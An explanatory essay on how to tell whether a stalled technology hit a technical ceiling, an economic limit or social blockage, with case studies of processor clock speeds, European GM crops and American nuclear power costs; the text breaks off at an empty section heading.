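# Telling technical ceilings from social blockage when forecasting stalled technologies

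## What can stall a technology, and why does the cause matter to a forecaster?

Technologies rarely improve at a steady pace. Many advance for a couple of decades, stall for a couple more, and then either resume or stay stalled. AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies the future of AI, lists 18 plateaus in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). The survey covers eleven long performance records, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the span of bridges and the energy of particle accelerators. The plateaus lasted from 5 to 53 years, with an average of 21. Long plateaus are clearly common, though these figures are rough. The group identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis, and several were still going when the data ended.

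When a technology stalls, a forecaster wants to know how long the stall will last and what might end it, and both depend on the cause. The technology may have reached a physical limit, it may cost too much, or society may have decided that it did not want more of it. If AI progress slows, the cause might be a limit on what current methods can do, a shortage of computing power, disappointing returns on investment, regulation, or developers choosing to hold back. These could look much the same from outside for the first year or two, yet they lead to different futures. Older technologies are a reasonable place to learn how to tell the causes apart, because we can see what happened after they stalled.

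### Four terms

A technology *stalls* when its rate of improvement or adoption falls below its earlier trend, or below what well-informed people expected, and stays there. A technology can therefore be stalled while still growing, if those people had good reason to expect much more of it.

A *technical ceiling* is a limit set by nature or current knowledge that would remain even if rules, opinion and funding were all favourable. Optical fibre reached one in 1985, and its capacity stood still for about five years. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* attributes the stall to the next generation of cable needing three design changes at once.

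An *economic limit* is a stall in which the technology works but costs more than buyers will pay, even without special restrictions. The average fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and was still flat in 1970. Cheap fuel is one possible reason, since a more efficient engine would have saved farmers little money.

A *social blockage* is a stall caused by law, regulation, public opposition, withdrawn public funding or deliberate restraint by developers. For example, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 the country had shut all four of its plants (AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power*, 2023).

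Real cases mix these causes. If a safety rule doubles a product's price, the result looks just like an economic limit. The definition includes the phrase "even without special restrictions" so that forecasters have to ask what the price would have been without the rule.

### The counterfactual

To sort a mixed case, ask what would have happened without the rule, the opposition or the funding cut. The answer is seldom all or nothing, so it helps to express it as a fraction. The *blocked share* is the part of the lost progress that would return if the social blockage went away:

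blocked share = (unblocked growth − actual growth) / (expected growth − actual growth)

Suppose analysts expected a technology to grow by 20% a year, but under a restriction it grew by 4%, a shortfall of 16 percentage points. If it would have grown by 12% without the restriction, then lifting the restriction would recover 8 of those 16 points, and the blocked share is one half. The other 8 points are due to cost or physical limits, or to the analysts expecting too much.

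That last possibility is serious. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, and how much of the gap was due to blockage depends on how much of the projection was realistic. In the worked example, cutting the expected growth from 20% to 14% raises the blocked share from one half to four fifths, even though the only thing that has changed is someone's view of an old forecast.

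The measure is also misleading when either of two obstacles would be enough to slow a technology. Suppose a ban and high costs would each, alone, hold growth to 4%. Lifting the ban then changes nothing, so the blocked share is zero, even though the ban alone will hold growth to 4% once costs fall.

A forecaster can't observe how a blocked technology would have grown without the block, and has to estimate it from a country without the restriction, a use the restriction doesn't cover, or a statistical model. The early electric car has been studied with a statistical model. Electric, steam and petrol cars were equal contenders in the United States in 1900, but petrol had won ten years later. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used a database of more than 36,000 car models to explain which technology manufacturers chose. They concluded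 that electricity grids arriving 15 or 20 years sooner would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, above all in cities. Figures in Bakker (2021), *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, suggest that the electric share might have reached 68–79% if the grids had arrived 20 years sooner.

Others have explained the same stall differently. The conventional account is that electric cars were expensive and technically inferior. Taalbi and Nielsen replied in Scientific American that the cars cost more, but not relative to what they could do, with an average range of about 90 miles per charge in the 1910s. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), attributed the decline to taste, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. This one well-documented event therefore has technical, infrastructure and cultural explanations. The infrastructure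 explanation at least comes with an estimate of how large the effect was. In the terms used here, it is closest to an economic limit, since the cars worked but owners lacked a cheap way to charge them.

Maas also gave a reason to expect that people looking back will mistake restraint for a technical ceiling more often than the reverse. People remember the dangerous technologies that arrived and mostly forget the ones that governments or firms gave up. When they do notice an abandoned project, they are tempted to infer that it was never viable and that its sponsors knew this. Maas conceded that this inference is sometimes right.

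### Why the cause changes the forecast

A technical ceiling lasts until somebody finds a new idea or approach. Progress in particle accelerators slowed each time an existing design reached diminishing returns and sped up when physicists invented another. The record temperature for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in a cold material, did not rise for 27 years from 1988. Elections and opinion polls do little to help predict when such a stall will end. Laboratory results are more useful, but they tend to come late.

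A social blockage can end with a vote, a war or a price shock. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, under a plan the government announced without public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants came to produce 70% of its electricity. Governments and voters can also reverse course. A German coalition decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then chose a phase-out itself after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Russia's invasion of Ukraine slightly delayed the last closures. Italians elected a pro-nuclear government in 2008, but in 2011 94% of voters rejected its plan for new reactors. A forecast for a blocked technology should therefore allow for sudden jumps, in either direction, on dates unrelated to engineering.

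Social blockages can still last for decades. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who did most of AI Impacts' work on this subject, pointed to regulation and opposition that had held back single technologies worldwide for around 50 years while other industries carried on. The fibre-optic ceiling lasted five years, so duration alone is weak evidence of what caused a stall.

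When a restriction on a technology ends, growth resuming from a lower level, at the old pace or a slower one, looks like a better default forecast than a rebound to the old trend. Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catch-up, and found one rough match. The land speed record made little progress from 1939 until 1963, when racing cars began to use jet engines, which had been developed for wartime aircraft. Even then the record fell short of its earlier trend. One reason, according to AI Impacts, is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. After biologists paused experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the pause, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. Another reason is that investors and skilled people leave a restricted field, and the people are slow to return.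 The evidence is limited, however, because few of the technologies in Heninger's graphs went through a clear ban followed by a clear repeal.

### How a blocked technology comes to look like a bad one

There is a further reason why freed technologies do not snap back, and it is also the main way in which a social cause disguises itself. Making things teaches people to make them more cheaply. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built:

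cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^−*b*, so the *learning rate*, the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^−*b*. If *b* = 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%.

Costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production, and each doubling takes twice as much production as the one before. If an industry has already produced ten years' worth of output at today's rate and never expands, its next doubling will take ten years, and the following two will take twenty and forty. Flat sales are therefore enough to almost stop costs from falling.

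Suppose a product costs 100, competes with a rival at 60, and has a learning rate of 20%, meaning that its cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. Without restrictions, output doubles every three years, so after fifteen years the product costs 33, well below its rival. If a restriction allows only one doubling in that time, it costs 80. An analyst looking at it in year fifteen would see a product that costs a third more than its rival and has barely improved recently. The restriction caused this but may have been repealed years earlier, so the analyst could easily mistake its effect for an economic limit.

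AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* applies this reasoning to nuclear power. It argues that regulation and opposition led to fewer plants and fewer small design experiments, which slowed learning and left reactors uncompetitive in many places. The argument is sound but incomplete. Wright's law can explain why costs stop falling, but not why American reactor costs rose from the late 1960s, so the rise must have another cause. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, projected the early learning rates forward to 2015 and estimated that reactors would have cost around a tenth of what they actually did. That calculation assumes the early rates would have lasted another half century, and Lang did not address what caused the reversal.

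The link between output and cost in Wright's law may run backwards, because falling prices raise sales. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the law on 51 products and found that it forecasts reasonably well, but usually no better than assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The two rules make the same prediction when cumulative output grows exponentially, as it does for most products, but very different predictions for a blocked technology. Blocking deployment does little lasting damage if cost falls with time regardless of output, but severe damage if cost falls only with output.

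American military production in the Second World War came close to an experiment on whether demand lowers costs, because the armed forces ordered what the fighting required with little regard to price, and orders rose steeply and then collapsed. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines this period. Output of one Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply the next spring, but the hours of labour per vehicle kept falling. A time trend unrelated to experience with the product accounted for a third of the cost decline in 152 monthly series on labour productivity, 60% in cost data on more than 500 products, and 54% in indices of contract prices. Experience accounted for the rest, roughly half. Its effect varied considerably between products and disappeared in the contract prices under one of the robustness checks,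 so the figure can't be applied to a new technology with much confidence.

It matters a lot for the invented product, though. If half of its cost decline (in logarithms) comes with time even under the restriction, the restricted version's cost falls to about 51 after fifteen years instead of 80. It would then undercut the rival as soon as the restriction ended.

### Three technologies that people declined to pursue

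Most writing about blocked technologies covers one case at a time. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is an attempt to collect such cases. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held off because it would have harmed others. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, so the collection can show that such restraint happens but not how often. Heninger completed three studies in March 2023.

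Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (AI Impacts, 2023) is about cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Heninger put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country had tried it, and two attempts since 2010 to run outdoor experiments had failed. Heninger describes several layers of opposition. Until 2006 a taboo limited publication to one or two papers a year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had passed 50 a year. Most climate scientists still oppose the technique, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. Governments will not deploy something that nobody has tested, and opponents of testing can point to the lack of evidence that it is safe. This is the same kind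 of feedback as the one from deployment to development, but one stage earlier.

The estimated loss of trillions depends on Heninger's disputable judgement that the side effects are much smaller than the damage from continued warming. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the frameworks for analysing such trade-offs as lacking and current governance as unfit for the task. If the risks are large, the actual loss is much smaller than the estimate.

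The nuclear study compares countries. France embraced reactors, the United States kept its existing ones but made new ones prohibitively expensive, Germany closed its fleet, and Italy gave them up decades ago. Uranium behaves the same way in all four, so a technical ceiling can't explain the differences. AI Impacts estimated that the United States forgoes $16 billion a year in direct savings, assuming that a fifth of its electricity moved from coal to nuclear power that was $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper. The direct saving over natural gas was marginal. The size of the loss therefore depends on which fuel the reactors would replace, at least before counting deaths from air pollution and damage to the climate.

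In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which gives results much sooner than waiting for people to catch it. Ethical concerns have slowed these trials, but dozens have gone ahead. The first for covid-19 came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Vaccine Challenge Trials* (2023) blames the incentives of research ethics boards, which are criticized when an approved study goes wrong but get little credit when one goes well. It estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner, worth $0.8–1.8 trillion to the United States. That estimate assumes preparation was complete by July 2020, but the study puts the fastest plausible preparation at eight months, so work would have had to start before anyone had identified the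 virus. Its estimates of American deaths avoided also vary widely, from 20,000 by one method to around 100,000 by another.

AI Impacts is unsure who would have received the money in its cases, and calls this uncertainty "the biggest reason for doubt" that they show strong resistance to temptation. It cannot say whether the temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion. Cleaner air from nuclear plants, for example, benefits the public but earns the utility nothing. The vaccine study suggests that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions in extra profit by launching two months earlier. In its later summary, however, the group is unsure that the companies could have captured that gain, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

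This doubt also affects the diagnosis of why a technology stalled. If nobody could have been paid for using it, it might have gone unused even without a taboo, and opposition blocked less than the headline losses imply. Heninger put the net gain from geoengineering to a single large country at around $10 billion a year, a hundredth or less of the global benefit. The gain to that one country is the figure to compare with the strength of the opposition.

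## What do clear cases of each kind of stall look like?

Two stalls make good reference points for harder cases because few people dispute their main causes. Computer processors stopped gaining clock speed in the mid-2000s because of the physics of transistors. Farmers in the Americas planted tens of millions of hectares of genetically modified (GM) crops, but European farmers have grown very few, mainly because European governments and much of the public did not want them.

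### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. In the 1990s, clock speed roughly doubled with each generation of chips, then levelled off. According to Wikipedia figures quoted in jpluimers's blog post *Dennard scaling* (2025), processors have stayed at about 4 gigahertz and about 100 watts since 2005.

The earlier growth depended on a set of design rules that Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, published in 1974. They start from the power that a transistor uses when it switches on and off:

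dynamic power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance measures how much charge the transistor needs for a given voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and cut the voltage by the same factor, the capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4. A smaller capacitance charges faster, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor is multiplied by 1/1.4 × 1/1.4² × 1.4, or about half. Each transistor also takes up half its former area, so twice as many fit on the chip and the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

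If the voltage stays fixed, power per transistor no longer falls as transistors shrink. Twice as many still fit in the same area, so power density doubles with every generation. After five generations, a chip that used 100 watts would use 3,200 watts at the same size. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame give a steeper rise, because transistors at constant voltage could also switch 1.4² times as fast. Using all of that speed would multiply power density by 1.4³, or about 2.7, each generation.

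Leakage stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to stay well above that or the transistor switches slowly. To keep cutting the supply voltage, engineers had to cut the threshold too. But a switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, and according to ACM Queue, this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The rate of this growth depends on the thermal voltage, which is set by temperature and does not shrink with the device.

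*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, works through the trade-off between leakage and speed. In one of its examples, raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts cuts leakage a hundredfold. At that rate, halving a threshold of 180 millivolts, roughly the best value for a chip running at one volt, would raise leakage about thirteenfold. The paper also cites a result by Nose and Sakurai that the best balance puts leakage at about 30% of active power, because a higher threshold would slow the chip too much. When the paper was published, supply voltages had barely fallen since the generation of chips with 130-nanometre features.

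A second kind of leakage appeared at about the same time. The insulating layer inside each transistor had become so thin that current passed through it. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that this happened once the layer was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers dealt with this leakage in 2007 by switching to a hafnium-based insulator. Clock speeds still stopped rising that year because the new material did not solve the threshold problem.

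No government had banned fast processors, and competing companies reached the limit at about the same time. The 2005 paper had authors from both Intel and IBM. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) revised the scaling rules because leakage now kept the supply voltage constant. Intel and its rival AMD began selling desktop processors with two cores, or processing units, in 2005. ARM in Britain and Fujitsu in Japan also moved to several cores in that decade.

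Adding cores was a way round the limit. Two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage. If halving the speed allows a voltage cut of 20%, the pair uses 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 64% of the original power. But this only works for programs that can be divided into parts that run side by side, and some can't. Chips therefore kept improving after 2005, but less evenly and with more effort from programmers. A forecaster tracking transistor counts would have seen no stall in those years.

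An attentive forecaster could have predicted this stall. Dennard's original paper noted that not all the voltages could keep scaling, and engineers were measuring the leakage well before clock speeds levelled off. The industry had faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when chips made with an older technology called nMOS grew too hot and manufacturers switched to CMOS, which used about a tenth of the power. Frank Wanlass had invented CMOS in 1963, so it was ready when manufacturers needed it, but no comparable replacement was ready in 2005.

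Even this case is not purely technical. Power density had already risen about thirtyfold while voltages were still falling, largely because designers chose to raise clock speeds faster than transistors were improving. This used up slack that a more cautious industry would have kept, so the plateau came sooner and more abruptly than the physics required. Economics also mattered, because the binding constraint was heat, and customers willing to pay for more elaborate cooling could have had somewhat faster chips. But better cooling would have delayed the plateau by only a generation or two, since power density was doubling with each generation.

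### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Farmers first planted GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Most varieties either tolerate a weedkiller or produce a protein that kills insects. The European Union already had an approval procedure for them, which remained formally in place throughout the stall but stopped working in practice.

*Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) describes how EU approvals of genetically modified (GM) products stalled. A company applied to one member state, which assessed the risks, and any other state could object. Disputed cases went to a committee of all the states, then to their ministers, and then to the European Commission, with no limit on how long the whole process could take. The last approval before the stall came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would act to suspend new authorisations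 until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Applications then got stuck at every stage. States kept asking for more information, and national authorities withheld final consent from some products that had passed every other step. Six countries also banned particular products that the EU had already approved, although the EU's scientific committees did not find the bans justified.

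The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up, and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute (WTO, 2006). It also found that the national bans did not rest on proper risk assessments. The finding against the moratorium was about delay, so it did not settle whether the crops were safe. Throughout the case, the EU denied that a moratorium existed. A forecaster could have detected the blockage within a year or two by counting approvals, but would have missed it by relying on official statements or the text of the law.

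The freeze ended in 2004, when the Commission approved two types of GM maize for import. By then, Europe was growing far less GM crop than the Americas. *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops* (James, 2004) put the world's GM area at 1.7 million hectares in 1996 and 81 million in 2004. Spain, the only EU country growing a significant amount, had 58,000 hectares. James chaired ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the crops, but the gap is far too large for bias to explain. Figures from Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* and the French food safety agency Anses show that the gap was wider still twenty years later.

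| GM crops, million hectares | 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47.6 | 75.4 |
| Argentina | 16.2 | 23.8 |
| Canada | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Brazil | 5.0 | 67.9 |
| Spain | 0.058 | 0.069 |

*Sources: James for 2004; Plantae for the Americas and Anses for Spain in 2024.*

Portugal, the only other EU country still growing GM crops in 2024, had 906 hectares. The EU therefore had about one in every 3,000 hectares of GM crops worldwide. The world total has since reached a record 216 million hectares, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

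A technical ceiling can't explain this, because the same seeds were on sale in both places. Differences in farming could explain some of it, and Romania is a useful check on how much. In 2004, Romania grew more than 50,000 hectares of GM soybeans. It had to give them up when it joined the EU in 2007, because the EU did not authorise them for growing. Only the rules had changed, since Romania's soil, climate and farmers were the same before and after.

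Imports point the same way. Europeans buy GM crops from abroad, which they would not do if they found the crops useless. Spain, for example, is a major consumer of GM animal feed, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The EU's GM rules cover the feed but not the meat from animals that eat it, nor cheese made with enzymes from GM microbes. Meat and cheese are *exempt uses*, meaning uses of the same technology to which the suspected restriction does not apply, and GM technology did well in them.

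### How much of the European gap was law?

The law was only part of the obstacle. In 2004 the Commission cleared 17 varieties of an insect-resistant maize called MON810 for planting in all 25 member states, but most farmers never took it up. The US Department of Agriculture, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), gave several reasons: nineteen countries had banned MON810 in all or part of their territory, activists threatened to destroy crops, GM produce was hard to sell, and most consumers viewed it negatively. The department blames "fear mongering" for those attitudes, but the US is a large exporter, so this explanation is less reliable than the department's description of the market. Monsanto, which developed MON810, took a similar view of the market in 2013, when it announced that it would stop seeking approval to grow new GM crops in the EU, which it called "effectively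 a conventional seed market" (ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013)).

Organised opposition and national bans count as social blockage under the definitions used here. A shopper's private preference for non-GM food is harder to classify. It is closer to an economic limit, because repealing every restriction would not make that shopper buy GM food, but campaigns and bans helped to form the preference.

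Spain gives a rough idea of how much GM maize farmers might plant where it is legal and opposition is weak. MON810 covered nearly a third of Spanish maize in 2013. If the whole EU had matched that share, it would have grown about 3.4 million hectares, roughly 25 times what Spain planted that year but still less than a twentieth of the GM crop area in the Americas. Even this is probably too high for MON810 alone, because the variety only pays where the corn borer, a pest, does serious damage. The estimate also leaves out soybeans, which made up 60% of the world's GM area in 2004 and which Europe grows much less of than the Americas do. So most of the gap in GM area between Europe and the Americas would have existed even without social blockage, though social blockage explains most of the GM planting that Europe did lose.

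Planting has also fallen in places where the law stayed the same. Spain's GM area halved between 2013 and 2024. Portugal's fell by 37% in 2025 alone, to 575 hectares, while its total maize area fell by only 3%. The *Relatório de Acompanhamento de 2025* (2026), from the Portuguese food and veterinary authority (DGAV), includes a survey of eight GM growers, all of whom reported an economic gain and found the rules easy to follow. Red tape therefore does not look like the cause of the decline, although eight farmers who chose to plant the crop are hardly a fair sample. Drought, maize prices and ageing varieties are all plausible causes. The ageing varieties could themselves be a result of the blockage, since MON810 dates from the 1990s and is still the only GM crop that EU farmers may grow.

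### The new European law

The EU has loosened part of the restriction. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the 2001 law on GM organisms also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for these plants. According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the old ones govern gene-edited plants until the new ones start to apply on 17 July 2028.

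Under the regulation, plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once the authorities have verified them. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GM rules and need a risk assessment and authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants with weedkiller tolerance or insecticidal traits cannot qualify for the easier route (Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). Those two traits, alone or together, accounted for essentially all the world's GM area in 2004. Gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms have no new route either (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). The reform may well bring new crops to European fields after 2028, but it gives little reason to expect a surge in the kinds that the Americas already grow.

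### What the two patterns predict

If a technical ceiling causes a stall, rival developers should slow down at about the same time, whatever their national laws. They should also keep pursuing the same goal by another route, as chipmakers did by adding cores. If a social blockage is the cause, progress should differ between territories, and adoption should change when a territory changes its rules.

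Both patterns have exceptions. A taboo that scientists share worldwide, like the one on geoengineering research, can stop work everywhere at once without any physical limit. Borders often coincide with differences in climate, wages or industry, so a gap between two countries is weaker evidence than a change within one country, such as Romania's. People also find ways round laws, as European livestock farmers did by importing the GM feed they could not easily grow. Ways round a physical limit usually look different, though. Chipmakers had to change the design of their product, whereas the farmers used the same feed grown elsewhere.

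## Was American nuclear power stopped by cost, regulation or opposition?

American nuclear power is a harder case than clock speeds or GM crops because there is good evidence for several explanations. Reactors became very expensive, regulators issued a stream of new rules, and a large protest movement fought individual plants. The industry's decline began before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years earlier.

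In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with about a hundred.

Much of that gap comes from a bad forecast of electricity demand. The AEC projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of electricity, but it supplied only 20%. Reaching the projected share would have taken about 280 reactors at the same output per reactor, so some 720 of the 900 missing reactors would still be missing. Blockage therefore can't explain much more than a fifth of the shortfall from the forecast of 1,000 reactors. This estimate is crude because cheap nuclear electricity would have raised demand, and reactors in 2000 ran for more of the year than those of the 1970s. Blockage could still explain anything up to 100% of the shortfall in market share.

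### Orders dried up before the accident

*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), published fourteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, traces the industry's history through order books and licensing records. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek reactor for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than a coal plant without any subsidy. General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 plants on these fixed-price, or "turnkey", terms before General Electric withdrew the offer in June 1966. The manufacturers lost money on these deals, according to The Texas Observer (1979). Reactors ordered in 1965 and 1966 cost about $240 per kilowatt, twice the initial estimates. The prices that convinced utilities nuclear power was cheap were therefore well below what the plants cost to build.

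Utilities ordered 31 reactors in 1967. They had little experience with nuclear plants, and the first ones appeared to have been finished on time and under budget. They also expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt, as larger coal plants had. Reactors ordered in 1968 were expected to cost an average of $155 per kilowatt, but those finished by the start of 1977 had cost about $460.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reported cost of reactors completed that year ($ per kW) |
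|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | 138 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | 146 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 188 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 251 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 362 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | 428 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | 560 |

*Source: Montgomery and Quirk. Costs are in the money of the day. Turnkey prices hold down the early figures, and the last two years come from a different federal series.*

Cost problems came first. In 1972, while orders were still rising, utilities in Florida and Iowa switched planned plants from nuclear back to coal, citing costs and delays. By 1973 some utilities could not finance their plans. One in Georgia deferred two reactors after state regulators refused it a rate increase. In 1974 growth in electricity demand slowed sharply because of higher energy prices, a recession and mild weather. Utilities had ordered plants expecting faster growth, and that year 36% of the reactors under construction were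 delayed, mostly at the utilities' request.

High interest rates are usually listed among the causes too, but they can't explain why new orders stopped, because borrowing became very expensive in real terms only after 1981. The yield on top-rated corporate bonds rose from 5.5% in 1967 to 8.4% in 1976, which strained utilities that had to pay interest for years before a plant earned anything. But inflation was also high, and the US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) found that the real interest rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. The higher real rates after 1981 hurt plants that were still under construction.

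By the start of 1977, the official forecast of 1,000 reactors by 2000 could be ruled out with simple arithmetic. The country had 59 working reactors and another 134 ordered but not finished, fewer than 200 in all. Licensing and building a reactor took about nine years, so reaching 1,000 would have required roughly 800 more orders by 1990, or 58 a year. Utilities had never ordered more than 38 in one year.

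### What analysts could show by 1978

Irvin Bupp of Harvard Business School and colleagues at Harvard and MIT published the first serious statistical study in December 1974. They found that the capital cost of nuclear plants had risen two to three times as fast as that of coal plants since the late 1960s, according to Komanoff's *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (1985). Coal plants faced the same inflation, construction unions and slump in demand, so if nuclear costs rose much faster, something specific to nuclear power caused the difference.

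Bupp's team thought licensing was driving up the cost of reactors. Plants that waited longer for a construction permit cost more in total, but construction time made no significant difference. The team concluded that opponents were using the licensing process to raise the price of a reactor to what those opponents believed it cost society.

Montgomery and Quirk agreed that licensing mattered but were less sure that opponents did. Between 1966 and 1970, the average wait for a permit rose from 13.8 to 40.8 months for contested applications and from 8.7 to 28.3 months for uncontested ones. The increase for uncontested applications was therefore nearly three-quarters as large, although there were only three of them in 1970. Officials may also have taken longer over every application in case someone challenged it. Montgomery and Quirk knew of no case in which opponents had persuaded a licensing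 board to refuse a permit.

Opponents had more success in changing the general rules. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a federal court ordered the AEC to consider all the environmental effects of a reactor before licensing it. Every plant that was not yet operating needed a new environmental statement, and one trade journal counted 48 plants whose construction was delayed. Montgomery and Quirk concluded that the main problem until 1970 was bottlenecks, because a rush of orders had overwhelmed factories, skilled trades and the AEC's reviewers. After 1970, they found, changes to rules and procedures that opponents had helped bring about were the main cause of the increase.

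The bottleneck explanation could be tested. In 1970 the president of Westinghouse Power Systems said that once the orders of 1966 and 1967 had cleared, plants should consistently take five years from order to operation. By 1976 they were taking nine. Costs didn't stabilize either. Between 1972 and 1976 the cost per kilowatt of newly completed reactors rose by 136%, while general construction prices rose by 49%, so reactors became nearly 60% more expensive relative to other construction.

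*Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants* (Mooz, 1978), a study from the research institute RAND, adjusted the costs of 39 plants for inflation and used regression to explain the differences between them. Komanoff credits Mooz's work with showing that real costs rose as fast in the second half of the 1970s as in the first. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian found that the industry was not learning to predict its costs. The Texas Observer quotes them as saying that utilities had underestimated the cost of reactors ordered in the early 1970s by as much as they had for much earlier ones.

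Some plants did far worse than average. In December 1977 the magazine Rain reported that the owner of the Shoreham reactor on Long Island was postponing its completion and raising its estimated cost almost every year. The latest estimate was about $1,416 per kilowatt, more than twice what the AEC's most recent cost study implied for a plant of that size.

A careful analyst could still have found reasons for optimism, including engineering estimates, which price the parts and labour that a typical plant needs. *Capital Costs of Nuclear Power Plants in Retrospective*, published in the International Atomic Energy Agency's IAEA Bulletin, compared estimates from 1969 and 1974 after removing inflation. The nuclear estimate had risen by a factor of 1.9 and the coal estimate by 1.8, which suggested that reactors had no special problem. But the estimators had assumed that pollution controls would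 cost coal plants about as much as safety rules cost reactors, and the bills for finished plants showed that this assumption was wrong.

Operating reactors made the industry look healthier than it was in the mid-1970s. In 1974, reactors that had opened the year before produced electricity at 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, including capital costs, compared with 1.8 cents for coal plants of the same age. But those reactors had been ordered in the 1960s. A utility considering a new one in 1975 faced an estimate of almost $700 per kilowatt, and it knew that such estimates were usually too low.

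### The first full account after the accident

Charles Komanoff, an independent energy analyst, published *Power Plant Cost Escalation* in 1981. Its main measure was the capital cost of new reactors divided by that of new coal plants. This ratio rose from 1.05 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1978, even with the cost of sulphur scrubbers included for the coal plants. Reactors have cheaper fuel, so they can cost more to build and still compete with coal, but Komanoff put the break-even ratio at only 1.2 to 1.4. Reactors completed in 1978 had therefore lost their cost advantage over coal before the Three Mile Island accident.

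Komanoff was not neutral and told a huge anti-nuclear rally in May 1979 that the industry was finished, but the book's forecasts did well. It predicted a ratio of 1.75 to 2.65 for reactors finished in the mid-to-late 1980s, and by 1985 Komanoff reported an average of 2.0 to 2.5 for those completed so far that decade. The Department of Energy had predicted in 1977 that a large reactor finished in 1986 would cost $1.1 billion, about half the actual cost after allowing for unexpected inflation and interest.

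The Three Mile Island accident seems to have added little to equipment costs. What Is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* reports that modifications to plants raised capital costs by 28% on average. Changes prompted by the accident made up only 12% of that increase, or about 3% of a plant's cost. Other regulation accounted for half of the increase, and the rest paid for changes that utilities chose to make their plants run better. These figures exclude the disruption on building sites, where the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour dropped abruptly between 1979 and 1980.

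### Where the money went

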